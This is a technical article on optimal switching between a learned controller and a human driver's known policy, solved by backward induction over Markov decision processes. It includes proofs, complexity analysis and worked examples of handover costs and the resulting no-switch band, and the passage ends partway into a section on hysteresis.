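# Optimal switching between a learned controller and a known human policy by backward induction

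## Two controllers for one system

*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) defines a semi-autonomous system as a machine that can run on its own under some conditions but may need a person to finish its task. The usual example is a car that can be steered by either a trained controller, which is software that has learned how to steer, or a human driver. Optimal switching is the problem of deciding which of them should steer at every step of the trip, so that the trip's cost is as low as possible on average. Cost here covers anything the designer wants to avoid, including collisions, demands on the driver's attention and the disturbance of switching control. If the designer knows how the road situation responds to steering, the cost of each outcome and how the driver behaves, an old method called backward induction finds an exact solution.

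The switching problem exists because neither controller is better in every situation. Zilberstein gives three ways in which a person can differ from a machine: the person may read the situation better, be able to do things the machine cannot, or be more or less skilled at the same action. One of his driving examples comes from a 2012 talk by Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's self-driving car project. A car can safely ignore a plastic bag blowing across the road but not a police officer signalling traffic to stop, and the sensing technology of that time could not reliably handle such cases. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) models a driver who can drive on every road and a car that can drive itself only on some of them, such as well-mapped ones. But people make mistakes even at tasks they know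 well, and they respond late when distracted.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a series of decisions whose results are partly random. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) defines a state as a description of the system at one point in time. For the car, it might include the lane, the speed and whatever lies ahead. An action is what the controller does at one step, such as steering left or braking. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the car will be in state s′ at the next step if the controller takes action a in state s. Each step also has a cost, which depends on the state and the action. The horizon, L, is the number of steps in one run of the task, numbered from t = 0 to t = L − 1.

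A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions, so a policy can include chance, which is useful for describing people. If a driver who meets a parked van pulls out around it seven times in ten and otherwise brakes, the human policy for that state gives pulling out a probability of 0.7 and braking 0.3. The machine policy has the same form. A third rule, the switching policy, chooses whether the human (H) or the machine (M) acts next, and the chosen party's own policy then determines the steering. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) points out that the switching policy has only two options, even though there may be hundreds of possible steering angles.

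The "Markov" in the name refers to an assumption: once the present state is known, the past adds nothing to a prediction of the next state. In symbols,

Pr(s_{t+1} | s_t, s_{t−1}, …, s_0) = Pr(s_{t+1} | s_t).

Boutilier and colleagues add that the Markov assumption is a property of the model, not of the system. If the state holds the car's position but not its speed, the next position depends on the previous position as well as the present one, and the assumption fails. Adding speed to the state fixes this. The same fix works for any model whose dynamics depend on a fixed number of past steps, but it makes the set of states larger.

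The value of a policy in a given state is the expected total cost from that state to the end of the run. The optimal value is the lowest that any policy can achieve. Most of the reinforcement learning literature, including *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, maximises rewards instead. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the same theory applies with "min" in place of "max".

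### Solving the last step first

Backward induction is easiest to see on a trip of two steps, t = 0 and t = 1. At each step the road is either clear or blocked by roadworks, and it starts clear. The costs below are invented, and those for H already include 1 for the driver's attention.

| Road | Cost of the step if M acts | Cost of the step if H acts |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 2 |
| Blocked | 10 | 4 |

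The choice of controller at t = 0 also affects what happens next. The machine keeps closely to its lane and ends up facing the roadworks with probability 0.8. The driver looks further ahead and moves over early, which lowers the probability to 0.1. For now, switching between them carries no penalty.

Begin at t = 1. Nothing follows this step, so the cheaper entry in each row is the right choice: M on a clear road, at a cost of 1, and H on a blocked one, at a cost of 4. These two numbers are the values of the two states at t = 1. Now go back to t = 0 and add to each option's immediate cost the expected value of the state it leads to:

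- M: 1 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.4
- H: 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.3

The driver should take the first step. With more steps the calculation repeats, one step further back each time. Writing v_t(s) for the optimal value of state s at step t, and c(s, x) for the expected cost of the step if x acts, the rule is

v_t(s) = min over x in {H, M} of [ c(s, x) + expected value of v_{t+1}(s′) ], with v_L(s) = 0.

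The best choice can depend on the step as well as the state. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes this as the general case for problems with a finite horizon. In the example, when the road is clear, H should act at t = 0 and M at t = 1, because by t = 1 there are no roadworks left to avoid.

Bellman's principle of optimality justifies deciding what to do at the end of a trip before knowing how the trip will go. The lecture notes *Overview of MDP Models* state that, from any state an optimal policy reaches with positive probability, the rest of the policy is optimal for the rest of the problem. Otherwise, replacing the rest with a lower-cost alternative would lower the cost of the whole policy, so the policy would not have been optimal. The argument relies on the Markov property. Future costs depend on the state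 the car is in and not on the route it took there, so backward induction needs only one number per state and step.

Backward induction also takes less work than comparing every switching policy, and the difference grows quickly with the number of situations. The two-step trip has three situations in which someone must choose (one at the start, two at the end), so there are 2³ = 8 possible switching policies, while backward induction needs six calculations. In an example from *The Dynamic Programming Algorithm*, lecture notes for a robotics course, a controller picks one of ten inputs in each of 31 situations. There are 10³¹ possible strategies, but backward induction examines only 310 options.

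### Why the order of decisions matters

A rule that considered only the cost of the present step would have chosen M at t = 0, since 1 is less than 2, and its expected total cost would have been 4.4 when 3.3 was possible. In *Statistical RL*, a university lecture course, Jamieson names the effect of actions on future states as the first difficulty of sequential decisions. In switching, the choice of controller affects which situations the car will meet later.

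There is a second link between steps. Changing hands usually has a price of its own, because a driver who has been looking elsewhere must work out what is going on. Let each change cost 2 in the example, and let the machine be in control when the trip begins. At t = 1 the cheapest choice now depends on who has been driving. On a blocked road after M, a handover to the driver costs 4 + 2 = 6, still better than 10. On a clear road after H, the driver keeps the wheel at a cost of 2, because giving it back to the machine would cost 1 + 2 = 3. The sums for t = 0 become:

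- M: 1 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.0
- H: 2 + 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.2

Now the machine should keep control, by a small margin. If the driver had been in control from the start, the cost would be 4.2 for keeping the driver and 8.0 for switching to the machine. The road and the step are the same in both cases, but the best controller is different. "Clear road" is therefore no longer a sufficient state, for the same reason that position without speed was not. As before, we fix this by adding the missing information to the state, which here is who was in control at the previous step. The value becomes v_t(s,d), where d is that previous controller.

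These links between steps distinguish switching from a better-known problem, learning to defer. In learning to defer, as *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes it, a system either uses its own prediction or delegates the case to an expert, who may be a person or another model. Delegating is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss is larger than the expert's fee. This is reasonable for one-off cases, such as a classifier passing a difficult X-ray to a radiologist, because the decision doesn't change the next patient's X-ray.

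The same rule goes wrong when applied to a sequence, as it did in the two-step trip. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, call it myopic. In their example, a learned policy recommends keeping a patient on pills, while the clinician would move the patient to injections. Deferring too late can do irreversible harm, but deferring too early burdens the clinician. Their method therefore compares deferring now with deferring one step later, accounting for the deferrals that may follow in either case. This is close to the switching problem. The main difference is that they apply a fixed penalty to every deferral and no extra penalty for switching controllers, so their model doesn't need to track who acted last.

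Unrelated cases can form a sequential decision problem if they share an expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that pass queries to experts with queues. Deferring is best when the model's expected loss on the query is above a threshold that depends on the time step and on how full the queue is. The thresholds come from the same kind of step-by-step value comparison as above.

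### Switching and blending

Switching also differs from blending, in which both parties act at once and the system combines their commands. A common formula, given in a review by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, is a weighted sum:

u = (1 − α) u_H + α u_M

Here u_H and u_M are the two commands and α, between 0 and 1, is the machine's share. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats switching as the case where α can only be 0 or 1. It also warns that a blended action may be worse than either party's own. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, averaging their commands can send the car straight into it.

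*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same robot arm, which a pretrained model controlled and volunteers could correct with a gamepad. Full takeover replaced the model's command with the volunteer's, while fixed blending averaged the two.

| Success rate | Model alone | Person alone | Fixed blending | Full takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot (13 people) | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
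| Simulation (14 people) | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 65.5% |

One of the simulated tasks required a long movement in the direction opposite to the model's, which is another instance of the averaging problem. But the results do not clearly favor switching, because a third method, which gave the model more weight the more its command agreed with the person's, did best in simulation, at 75.0%, and reached 67.2% on the physical robot. The study's significance tests compared each method with the person or the model alone, but did not compare takeover with blending. In *SAPS*, the person decided when to step in, so the results provide little evidence about a switching policy computed in advance. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), a user study of people steering a telepresence robot, found no significant difference between shared control and switching.

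Another argument for switching is that blending keeps the operator occupied. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) says that blending needs the operator's input at every time step. That seems too broad, because under fixed blending in *SAPS* the model had full control whenever the gamepad was idle, and people were active for a little under half of the time. I think what a known human policy describes is a better reason to treat switching separately, and the decisive one for the mathematics.

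The human policy records how a person acts when in sole control. A driver who feels the wheel pulling against every input will probably steer differently, so the recorded probabilities would no longer apply.

### Where the problem comes from

Researchers first posed this question as one of adjustable autonomy, in which a system varies how much it decides for itself. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) identified the field's central problem as whether and when to transfer control. They criticised methods that transfer control once and then wait, and used MDPs to plan sequences of transfers for Electric Elves, a team of software assistants in their own research group. Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues computed plans for when a robot should ask for a supervisor's attention or transfer control in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative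 Control and Adjustable Autonomy*. Zilberstein (2015) set out the wider programme for semi-autonomous systems, and Wray and colleagues (2016) defined a model with "exactly one actor in control at a time" and a state that records which one. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues (2020) gave the switching recursion for a known human policy. Banik and Hovakimyan recast the problem in *Flip Co-op* (2025) as a cooperative game in which human and machine share one cost and either can move to change who is in control. In *Flip-Team* (2026), they note that the shared cost makes such a game equivalent to an MDP with several agents.

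## The recursion that decides who should be in control

The two-step trip contains every part of the general problem. In the first version of their paper (February 2020), Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues state the problem for any finite number of states, actions and steps, and prove that backward induction solves it.

### What a run costs

The model has a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A. Write p_H(a | s) for the human policy and p_M(a | s) for the machine policy. At each step t, the switching policy maps the present state s_t and the previous controller d_{t−1} to a controller d_t, which may be the same one as before. That controller draws an action a_t from its own policy, and the environment moves to s_{t+1} with probability p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). The total cost of a run is

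sum over t = 0, …, L − 1 of [ c_e(s_t, a_t) + λ1 · 1{d_t = H} + λ2 · 1{d_t ≠ d_{t−1}} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. The environment cost c_e covers what happens on the road, such as hitting an obstacle. The control cost λ1 is the price of each step on which the human drives, and the switching cost λ2 is the price of each change of controller. Neither price is negative. The symbol d_{−1} stands for whoever was in control before the run began. In the two-step trip, λ1 was 1 and λ2 was 2.

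The aim is to minimise the expected value of this sum. At each step, both the controller's choice of action and the environment's response are random.

The two-step trip showed why a switching cost makes the previous controller part of the state, and Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022) give the same reason in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, the journal version of the paper. The augmented state (s,d) doubles the number of states from |S| to 2|S|. Adding the previous controller is enough because λ2 depends only on whether the controller has just changed. If the switching cost rose with the time the driver had spent idle, the state would also need a counter for that time.

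### The two sums

For every step t and augmented state (s,d), the method compares the expected cost of letting M act now with that of letting H act now, assuming the best possible switching afterwards:

q_M = λ2 · 1{d = H} + Σ_a p_M(a | s) [ c_e(s,a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s,a) v_{t+1}(s′, M) ]

q_H = λ1 + λ2 · 1{d = M} + Σ_a p_H(a | s) [ c_e(s,a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s,a) v_{t+1}(s′, H) ]

The first term in q_H is λ1, for the driver's attention. The second adds λ2 for the handover if the machine was in control until now. The sum over a then averages over the driver's possible actions, weighting each by its probability under the human policy. Each action has an immediate environment cost and an expected future cost, which the inner sum computes by averaging the next step's values over the possible next states.

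The H in v_{t+1}(s′, H) is the controller that acts at step t, which becomes the previous controller at step t + 1. The two sums therefore use different columns of the value table, which is how the recursion accounts for later switching costs. A handover that doesn't seem justified for one step may be worthwhile if the driver will be needed for the next five, because keeping the driver in control adds no further λ2.

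The value is the smaller of the two sums,

v_t(s,d) = min(q_M, q_H), with v_L(s,d) = 0 for every s and d,

and the rule is to choose M if q_M is strictly smaller and H otherwise. Ties go to the human, but this is only a convention, since both choices then have the same expected cost.

The previous controller d appears in each sum only in the λ2 term. Switching controllers is therefore optimal only if it reduces the other terms by at least λ2 in total, which produces the no-switch band examined in the next section.

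### The algorithm

The inputs are the two policies, the transition probabilities, the environment costs, λ1, λ2 and L.

1. Set v_L(s,d) = 0 for every state s and for d = H and d = M.
2. Start with t = L − 1.
3. For every augmented state (s,d), compute q_M and q_H from the values for step t + 1.
4. If q_M < q_H, record M as the choice for (t, s, d) and set v_t(s,d) = q_M. Otherwise record H and set v_t(s,d) = q_H.
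5. If t > 0, lower t by 1 and go back to step 3. If t = 0, stop.

The result is a table with 2|S|L entries, each H or M. All the computation happens before the trip, so on the road the car only looks up the entry for the current step, state and previous controller.

### Why no other switching policy does better

Let V^π_t(s,d) be the expected cost from step t onwards under a switching policy π. By definition, v_t(s,d) is the lowest such cost that any π can achieve. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that v_t(s,d) equals min(q_M, q_H) by showing that it can be neither lower nor higher.

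The optimal cost v_t(s,d) cannot be lower than min(q_M, q_H). Take any switching policy π that puts x in control at step t. Its expected cost V^π_t(s,d) is q_x with V^π_{t+1}(s′,x) in place of v_{t+1}(s′,x). No policy can do better than v_{t+1} from any next state, so V^π_{t+1}(s′,x) is at least v_{t+1}(s′,x) for every s′. Since the weights in the sum are probabilities, which are never negative, V^π_t(s,d) is at least q_x, and therefore at least min(q_M, q_H). This holds for every π, including the best one.

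It cannot be higher either, because there is a policy whose cost is exactly min(q_M, q_H). This policy picks the controller with the smaller sum at step t and switches optimally from step t + 1. The augmented state at step t + 1 isn't known in advance, so the later choices must be optimal from every such state. Backward induction has already produced a policy that does this. Such a policy can exist because a switching policy is a table with a separate entry for each step and augmented state, so the choice for one state doesn't restrict the choice for another.

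The two halves together prove the claim for step t if the table is optimal from step t + 1 onward. The claim holds at step L because the remaining cost there is zero under every policy. By backward induction, it then holds at every earlier step down to t = 0.

In the journal version, Balazadeh and colleagues base the first half on the general inequality that the minimum of an average is at least the average of the minimums. For the car, this means that planning the rest of the trip before seeing the next stretch of road cannot do better than planning it afterward.

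The proof assumes that costs add up over steps and that the driver's behaviour depends only on what the state records. The driver does not have to be good, or even sensible. Balazadeh and colleagues remark that their results also hold if a policy depends on the previous controller as well, so the model can include a driver who steers less accurately on the first step after a handover, with p_H(a | s,d) in place of p_H(a | s).

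### Coin flips and longer memories

The recursion considers only deterministic switching policies, which always make the same choice given the same step, state and previous controller. A designer might wonder whether a policy that sometimes chooses at random could do better.

Suppose the policy gives control to H with probability ρ and to M with probability 1 − ρ, then switches optimally afterwards. Its expected cost is ρ q_H + (1 − ρ) q_M. A weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller one, so always picking the controller with the lower expected cost is at least as good. At the start of the two-step trip, with the machine in control, q_M was 6.0 and q_H was 6.2, so a fair coin would give 6.1. If the policy also randomizes at later steps, the same argument applies to each of those steps, starting from the last.

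Remembering more of the trip doesn't help either. The inequality in the first half of the proof would still hold if π consulted the entire history, because v_{t+1} would still be the lowest achievable cost from the next augmented state. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, rely on the same fact that in finite-horizon MDPs it is enough to consider policies that depend only on the step number and the present state.

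### How much work it takes

At first sight the number of actions matters a great deal, because both sums run over all of them. But the switching policy never chooses an action. It chooses between two averages, and the designer can compute these in advance. For each controller x, let

P_x(s′ | s) = Σ_a p_x(a | s) p(s′ | s,a)

be the probability of moving from s to s′ when x acts, and let C_x(s) = Σ_a p_x(a | s) c_e(s,a) be the expected environment cost. Preparing these tables takes about 2|S|²|A| multiplications. After that the actions are gone from the problem, and the two sums become

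q_x = λ1 · 1{x = H} + λ2 · 1{x ≠ d} + C_x(s) + Σ_{s′} P_x(s′ | s) v_{t+1}(s′, x).

The sum over s′ has |S| terms. It doesn't depend on d, so the same value works for both previous controllers, and each step computes it once for every pair of s and x. That takes 2|S|² multiplications per step and 2L|S|² for the whole run, so the work grows linearly with the horizon and quadratically with the number of states.

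The simulated driving task in the journal version has about 1,875 states, three actions and ten steps. The preparation takes about 21 million multiplications and the recursion about 70 million. Together they take an ordinary computer well under a second.

Switching saves more computation when there are many actions. *Quantum Algorithms for Finite-horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the standard method for choosing actions directly at order |S|²|A|L lookups of the model. With 300 steering angles and 1,000 steps, that is 300,000|S|², while switching between two fixed policies takes 2,600|S|², including preparation. This comparison assumes that the policies and transition probabilities stay the same throughout the run. If they change from step to step, the designer has to prepare new tables each time, and the total number of lookups again scales with the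 number of actions.

Doubling the number of states doubles the work here rather than quadrupling it, even though the work normally grows with the square of that number. After x acts, the next augmented state must be (s′, x), so only half of the 2|S| augmented states can follow. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same kind of count in a different problem, where the augmented state records the cost so far. Only a limited number of cost totals can follow any given one, so backward induction can skip the rest.

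The quadratic growth in |S| is harder to avoid. Luo and colleagues prove that on a conventional computer every method needs at least order |S|²|A| lookups in the worst case, even for an approximate answer. Their result is about ordinary MDPs, but any MDP with two actions is also a switching problem in which H always takes one action, M always takes the other, and λ1 and λ2 are zero. The worst-case quadratic growth therefore applies to switching too. Real roads often need less computation, since a car can reach only a few states from any given one and the sum can skip the others.

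A horizon of L = 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write down, but the algorithm has to go through a million rounds. Balaji and colleagues proved that finding the right first choice is EXPTIME-complete when the input gives the horizon in binary, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every MDP of this kind in time polynomial in the number of digits of L. They also point out that exact values may need more and more digits as the rounds go on, which adds work that a count of multiplications leaves out. Neither problem matters much for a trip of a few thousand steps.

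### How good the optimum can be

The optimal value lies between two numbers that the designer can compute separately. One is the cost of not switching at all.

Leaving the driver in charge for the whole run is itself a switching policy, and so is leaving the machine in charge. The optimum is the best of all switching policies, so it can't be worse than either. Let W_x(s) be the expected total cost of a run that starts in s with x in control throughout, including λ1 per step if x is the human. Then

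v_0(s,d) ≤ W_x(s) + λ2 · 1{x ≠ d}, for x = H and for x = M.

The last term accounts for the switch that may be needed at the start to put x in control. For the two-step trip with the machine initially in control, the costs are as follows.

| Switching policy | Environment cost | Control cost | Switching cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M throughout | 9.2 | 0 | 0 | 9.2 |
| H throughout | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
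| Optimal | 3.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

The guarantee applies only to the total cost. In this example, the optimal policy has a higher environment cost than the driver alone, 3.6 against 2.2, and its total is lower only because it saves on attention and switching. "Never worse than the human" is therefore a statement about safety only when λ1 and λ2 are both zero, which makes the total equal to the environment cost.

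The optimum can also be much better than either controller alone. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) gives an example in which two policies are equally poor but switching between them is optimal. For a simple case of this kind, suppose a trip has one stretch of motorway and one stretch of town. The machine has an environment cost of 0 on the motorway and 10 in town, and the driver has the reverse. Either alone has a cost of 10, but one handover at the edge of town reduces the environment cost to 0, leaving only λ1 and λ2.

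Cheng and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule, which in each state follows whichever policy would do better if left in charge for the rest of the run. They prove that this rule is never worse than any of the given policies. Their setting has no switching cost, but the argument still works with one if the comparison includes λ2 for changing controller. The rule needs only the values of the two controllers on their own, but it isn't optimal in general because it compares them as if no further switch could happen. If the machine alone beats the driver alone in every state, the rule never chooses the driver, even where one step of human steering would help. Backward induction finds such cases because v_{t+1} includes the benefit of switching back.

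The other limit is the best that anyone could do in the same environment. Let u_0(s) be the lowest expected environment cost of a policy that can choose any action in any state. Every switching policy produces some sequence of actions, so its environment cost is at least u_0(s), and the control and switching costs can only add to that. Therefore

u_0(s) ≤ v_0(s,d).

Equality requires the right behaviour to be available already from the human or the machine. The driver in the first section pulls out around a parked van seven times in ten and otherwise brakes. If the machine always brakes and pulling out is right, no switching policy can make the car pull out more than seven times in ten. Switching only selects between the two behaviours, so it cannot help in a state where both are wrong.

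The two bounds help in deciding what to improve. If the cost of using the better controller alone, including any initial switch, is already close to u_0(s), switching can reduce it only slightly. If v_0(s,d) is far above u_0(s), improving the machine's policy, or lowering the cost of human attention and handovers, may help more than any refinement of the switching rule.

### What became of the result

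The 2022 journal version no longer has a section on the known human policy. It covers teams with any number of members, human or machine, whose policies the designer may not know. It also replaces λ1 and λ2 with a more general control cost c_c(x) for each member x and a more general switching cost c_x(x,d) for each pair.

The recursion is still there, as the paper's first theorem. In place of each known probability distribution, it has an uncertainty set, which contains all the distributions that the data so far make plausible, and it takes the minimum over that set:

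v_t(s,d) = min over x of [ c_c(x) + c_x(x,d) + min over p_x of Σ_a p_x(a | s) ( c_e(s,a) + min over p of Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s,a) v_{t+1}(s′,x) ) ].

If every set contains only the true distribution, the two inner minimums are each taken over a single element and disappear. Suppose also that the team is just H and M, that c_c is λ1 for the human and 0 for the machine, and that any change of controller adds a penalty of λ2. The recursion then reduces to min(q_M, q_H), the recursion of 2020. The paper's driving experiments use penalties of exactly this form, with λ1 = 0.2 and λ2 = 0.1 in one setting and both zero in the other. The known-policy result is thus a special case of the later theorem, although the journal version doesn't present it as one.

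The closely related *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) also takes both parties' control policies as known and works backwards with one value function per controller, corresponding to v_t(s,H) and v_t(s,M). It gives each party a separate penalty for taking part in a transfer, so a handover and a takeback can have different penalties, and it allows for human overrides that fail. But each controller responds to a given state with one fixed input, so the model can't represent a driver who pulls out seven times in ten. The states are also continuous, like a car's exact position and speed. For linear systems with quadratic costs, Banik and Hovakimyan derive formulas that replace the table of states. For other systems, they note in their companion paper, the designer must divide the state space into cells or approximate the values, and the work grows quickly as the state gains more variables.

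## A worked example and the shape of the optimal rule

A three-step trip is short enough to solve by hand, yet long enough for a handover to be worthwhile at one step and not at the next. The road is either clear or has traffic, and we set L = 3, λ1 = 0.5 and λ2 = 1. On a clear road, the environment cost is 0 for the driver and 1 for the machine. In traffic, it is 4 for the driver and 2 for the machine. A clear road stays clear with probability 0.9, and traffic clears with probability 0.5, whoever drives. Unlike in the earlier two-step trip, the choice of controller doesn't affect what the car will meet, so one step's choice affects the next only by determining who is in control.

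With λ1 included, but before any switching cost, one step costs:

| Road | H acts | M acts |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5 | 1 |
| Traffic | 4.5 | 2 |

### Working back from the last step

The last step is t = 2, so the cost of each choice there is the cost of that step, plus 1 if control switches. On a clear road with H in control, keeping H costs 0.5 and a takeback costs 1 + 1 = 2. With M in control, keeping M costs 1 and a handover costs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. In traffic with H in control, keeping H costs 4.5 and a takeback costs 2 + 1 = 3. With M in control, keeping M costs 2 and a handover costs 4.5 + 1 = 5.5. Taking the smaller cost in each state gives v_2(clear,H) = 0.5, v_2(clear,M) = 1, v_2(traffic,H) = 3 and v_2(traffic,M) = 2.

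At t = 1, each option also includes the expected value of the next step, with whoever acts now as the previous controller:

- Clear, H acts: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.25
- Clear, M acts: 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.1
- Traffic, H acts: 4.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.25
- Traffic, M acts: 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5

Switching controllers adds 1 to the cost. If M has been driving on a clear road, a handover costs 2.25, slightly more than the 2.1 for keeping M. In traffic, a takeback costs 4.5, well below the 6.25 for keeping the driver. So v_1 = 1.25, 2.1, 4.5, 3.5.

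The same sums for t = 0 are:

- Clear, H acts: 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 2.075
- Clear, M acts: 1 + 0.9 × 2.1 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 3.24
- Traffic, H acts: 4.5 + 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 7.375
- Traffic, M acts: 2 + 0.5 × 2.1 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 4.8

Now a handover on a clear road costs 2.075 + 1 = 3.075, which is less than 3.24, so the machine should give up control. The complete solution is:

| Step | (clear,H) | (clear,M) | (traffic,H) | (traffic,M) |
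|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 2.075, keep H | 3.075, hand over | 5.8, take back | 4.8, keep M |
| t = 1 | 1.25, keep H | 2.1, keep M | 4.5, take back | 3.5, keep M |
| t = 2 | 0.5, keep H | 1, keep M | 3, take back | 2, keep M |

### Two shortcuts that miss the handover

Comparing only the cost of the present step fails here, as it did on the two-step trip. With M driving on a clear road, that cost is 1.5 for a handover and 1 for staying with M. These costs are the same at every step, so the machine would never hand over.

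Comparing costs over the whole trip doesn't help if the designer treats a handover as final. A driver who stays in control for all three steps has an expected cost of 2.46, or 3.46 including the handover. The machine alone has an expected cost of 3.24, so the designer would still leave it in control.

The optimal policy hands over at t = 0 and takes control back as soon as traffic appears. Its cost of 3.075 is 0.385 below that of a permanent handover, and this difference is the value of being able to take control back. With probability 0.1 there is traffic at t = 1, and taking control back then lowers the expected cost of the remaining steps from 7 to 4.5. With probability 0.09 traffic first appears at t = 2, and taking control back then lowers the cost of the last step from 4.5 to 3. The total expected saving is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.09 × 1.5 = 0.385. The machine takes control back in only 19% of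 trips, but without that option the handover would not be worthwhile.

| Plan, starting at (clear,M) | Environment cost | Control cost | Switching cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M throughout | 3.24 | 0 | 0 | 3.24 |
| Permanent handover | 0.96 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.46 |
| Handover, then takeback in traffic | 0.53 | 1.355 | 1.19 | 3.075 |

### The no-switch band

The choices in the solution all follow from one quantity. The human advantage D_t(s) is how much cheaper it is to have H rather than M act now, counting the control cost and all later costs but not the cost of switching now. With C_x and P_x as the expected environment costs and transition probabilities under controller x,

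D_t(s) = [ C_M(s) + Σ_{s′} P_M(s′ | s) v_{t+1}(s′, M) ] − [ λ1 + C_H(s) + Σ_{s′} P_H(s′ | s) v_{t+1}(s′, H) ].

If M was in control, choosing H adds λ2 to the second bracket, so q_M − q_H = D_t(s) − λ2. If H was in control, choosing M adds λ2 to the first, so q_M − q_H = D_t(s) + λ2. The recursion picks M only when q_M is strictly smaller, which gives two rules:

- From M, hand over if D_t(s) is at least λ2.
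- From H, take back if D_t(s) is below −λ2.

Between these limits, whoever is in control keeps it. This range is the no-switch band. In the example it runs from −1 to 1.

| Human advantage | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.165 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Traffic | −2.575 | −2.75 | −2.5 |

On the clear road, the advantage is above the band at t = 0 and inside it afterwards, so a machine in control hands over to the driver only at the first step. In traffic, the advantage is always below the band, so a driver in control should always hand over to the machine.

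If a handover and a takeback have different costs, as Balazadeh and colleagues allow, the band runs from minus the takeback cost to plus the handover cost, so its width is the sum of the two. *Optimal Switching at Poisson Random Intervention Times* (2013), which studies switching between two regimes at random moments, requires only that this sum be positive, so one of the costs could be negative. *On the Finite Horizon Optimal Switching Problem with Random Lag* (2018) similarly assumes, for any number of modes, that every loop of switches has a positive total cost. Without such assumptions, switching back and forth could by itself reduce the total cost. In the model of Banik and Hovakimyan, the human's cost of taking control can also vary with the state, which would make the band wider in some states than in others.

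### Why the last steps are different

A handover costs 1 immediately, and the savings over the remaining steps have to make up for it. On a clear road the driver saves 0.5 per step. One step isn't enough, and two would be just enough only if the road were certain to stay clear.

The effect of time becomes clearer with a recursion for D itself. Consider the gap v_{t+1}(s′, M) − v_{t+1}(s′, H), which is the benefit of arriving at s′ with the driver already in control. Inside the band it equals D_{t+1}(s′), because each controller would carry on. Above the band, H acts next in either case, and starting with M only adds the price of a handover, so the gap is λ2. Below the band it is −λ2 for the same reason. Since the road in this example changes in the same way whoever drives,

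D_t(s) = g(s) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s) clip(D_{t+1}(s′)).

Here g(s) is the driver's saving on the present step, which is 0.5 on a clear road and −2.5 in traffic. The function clip replaces anything above λ2 with λ2 and anything below −λ2 with −λ2. For the clear road this gives

- t = 2: 0.5
- t = 1: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.85
- t = 0: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.165

Adding a step at the beginning of the trip gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.3. Each further step also gives 1.3, because clip turns both 1.165 and 1.3 into 1. So for a trip of any length, the machine should hand over on a clear road if at least three steps remain, and otherwise keep control.

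This reluctance makes sense if the trip ends at L. If L is only how far ahead the designer plans and the car keeps driving afterwards, the reluctance is an artefact of setting v_L to zero. The designer can avoid it by making each plan longer than the part the car will follow, and computing a new plan before the car reaches the last steps.

Takebacks in traffic have no such cutoff, because the machine saves 2.5 in a single step, which covers the switching cost even at t = 2. *A Problem of Finite-Horizon Optimal Switching and Stochastic Control for Utility Maximization* (2023) finds a similar one-sided pattern for a worker who can move between two jobs before a mandatory retirement date. When too little time remains, the worker never moves to the better-paid job, because the extra income would no longer cover the cost of moving. But a worker who is wealthy enough may still move back to the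 less demanding job at any time before retirement.

In continuous time, *On the Finite Horizon Optimal Switching Problem with Random Lag* adopts assumptions under which switching at the final moment is never optimal. That moment corresponds to t = 3 in the car's trip, when the last step is over. At t = 2 the choice of controller still affects a whole step, so switching can be worthwhile.

### Hysteresis in markets and queues

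At t = 1 on a clear road, whichever of H and M drove before should keep driving. Economists and control theorists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

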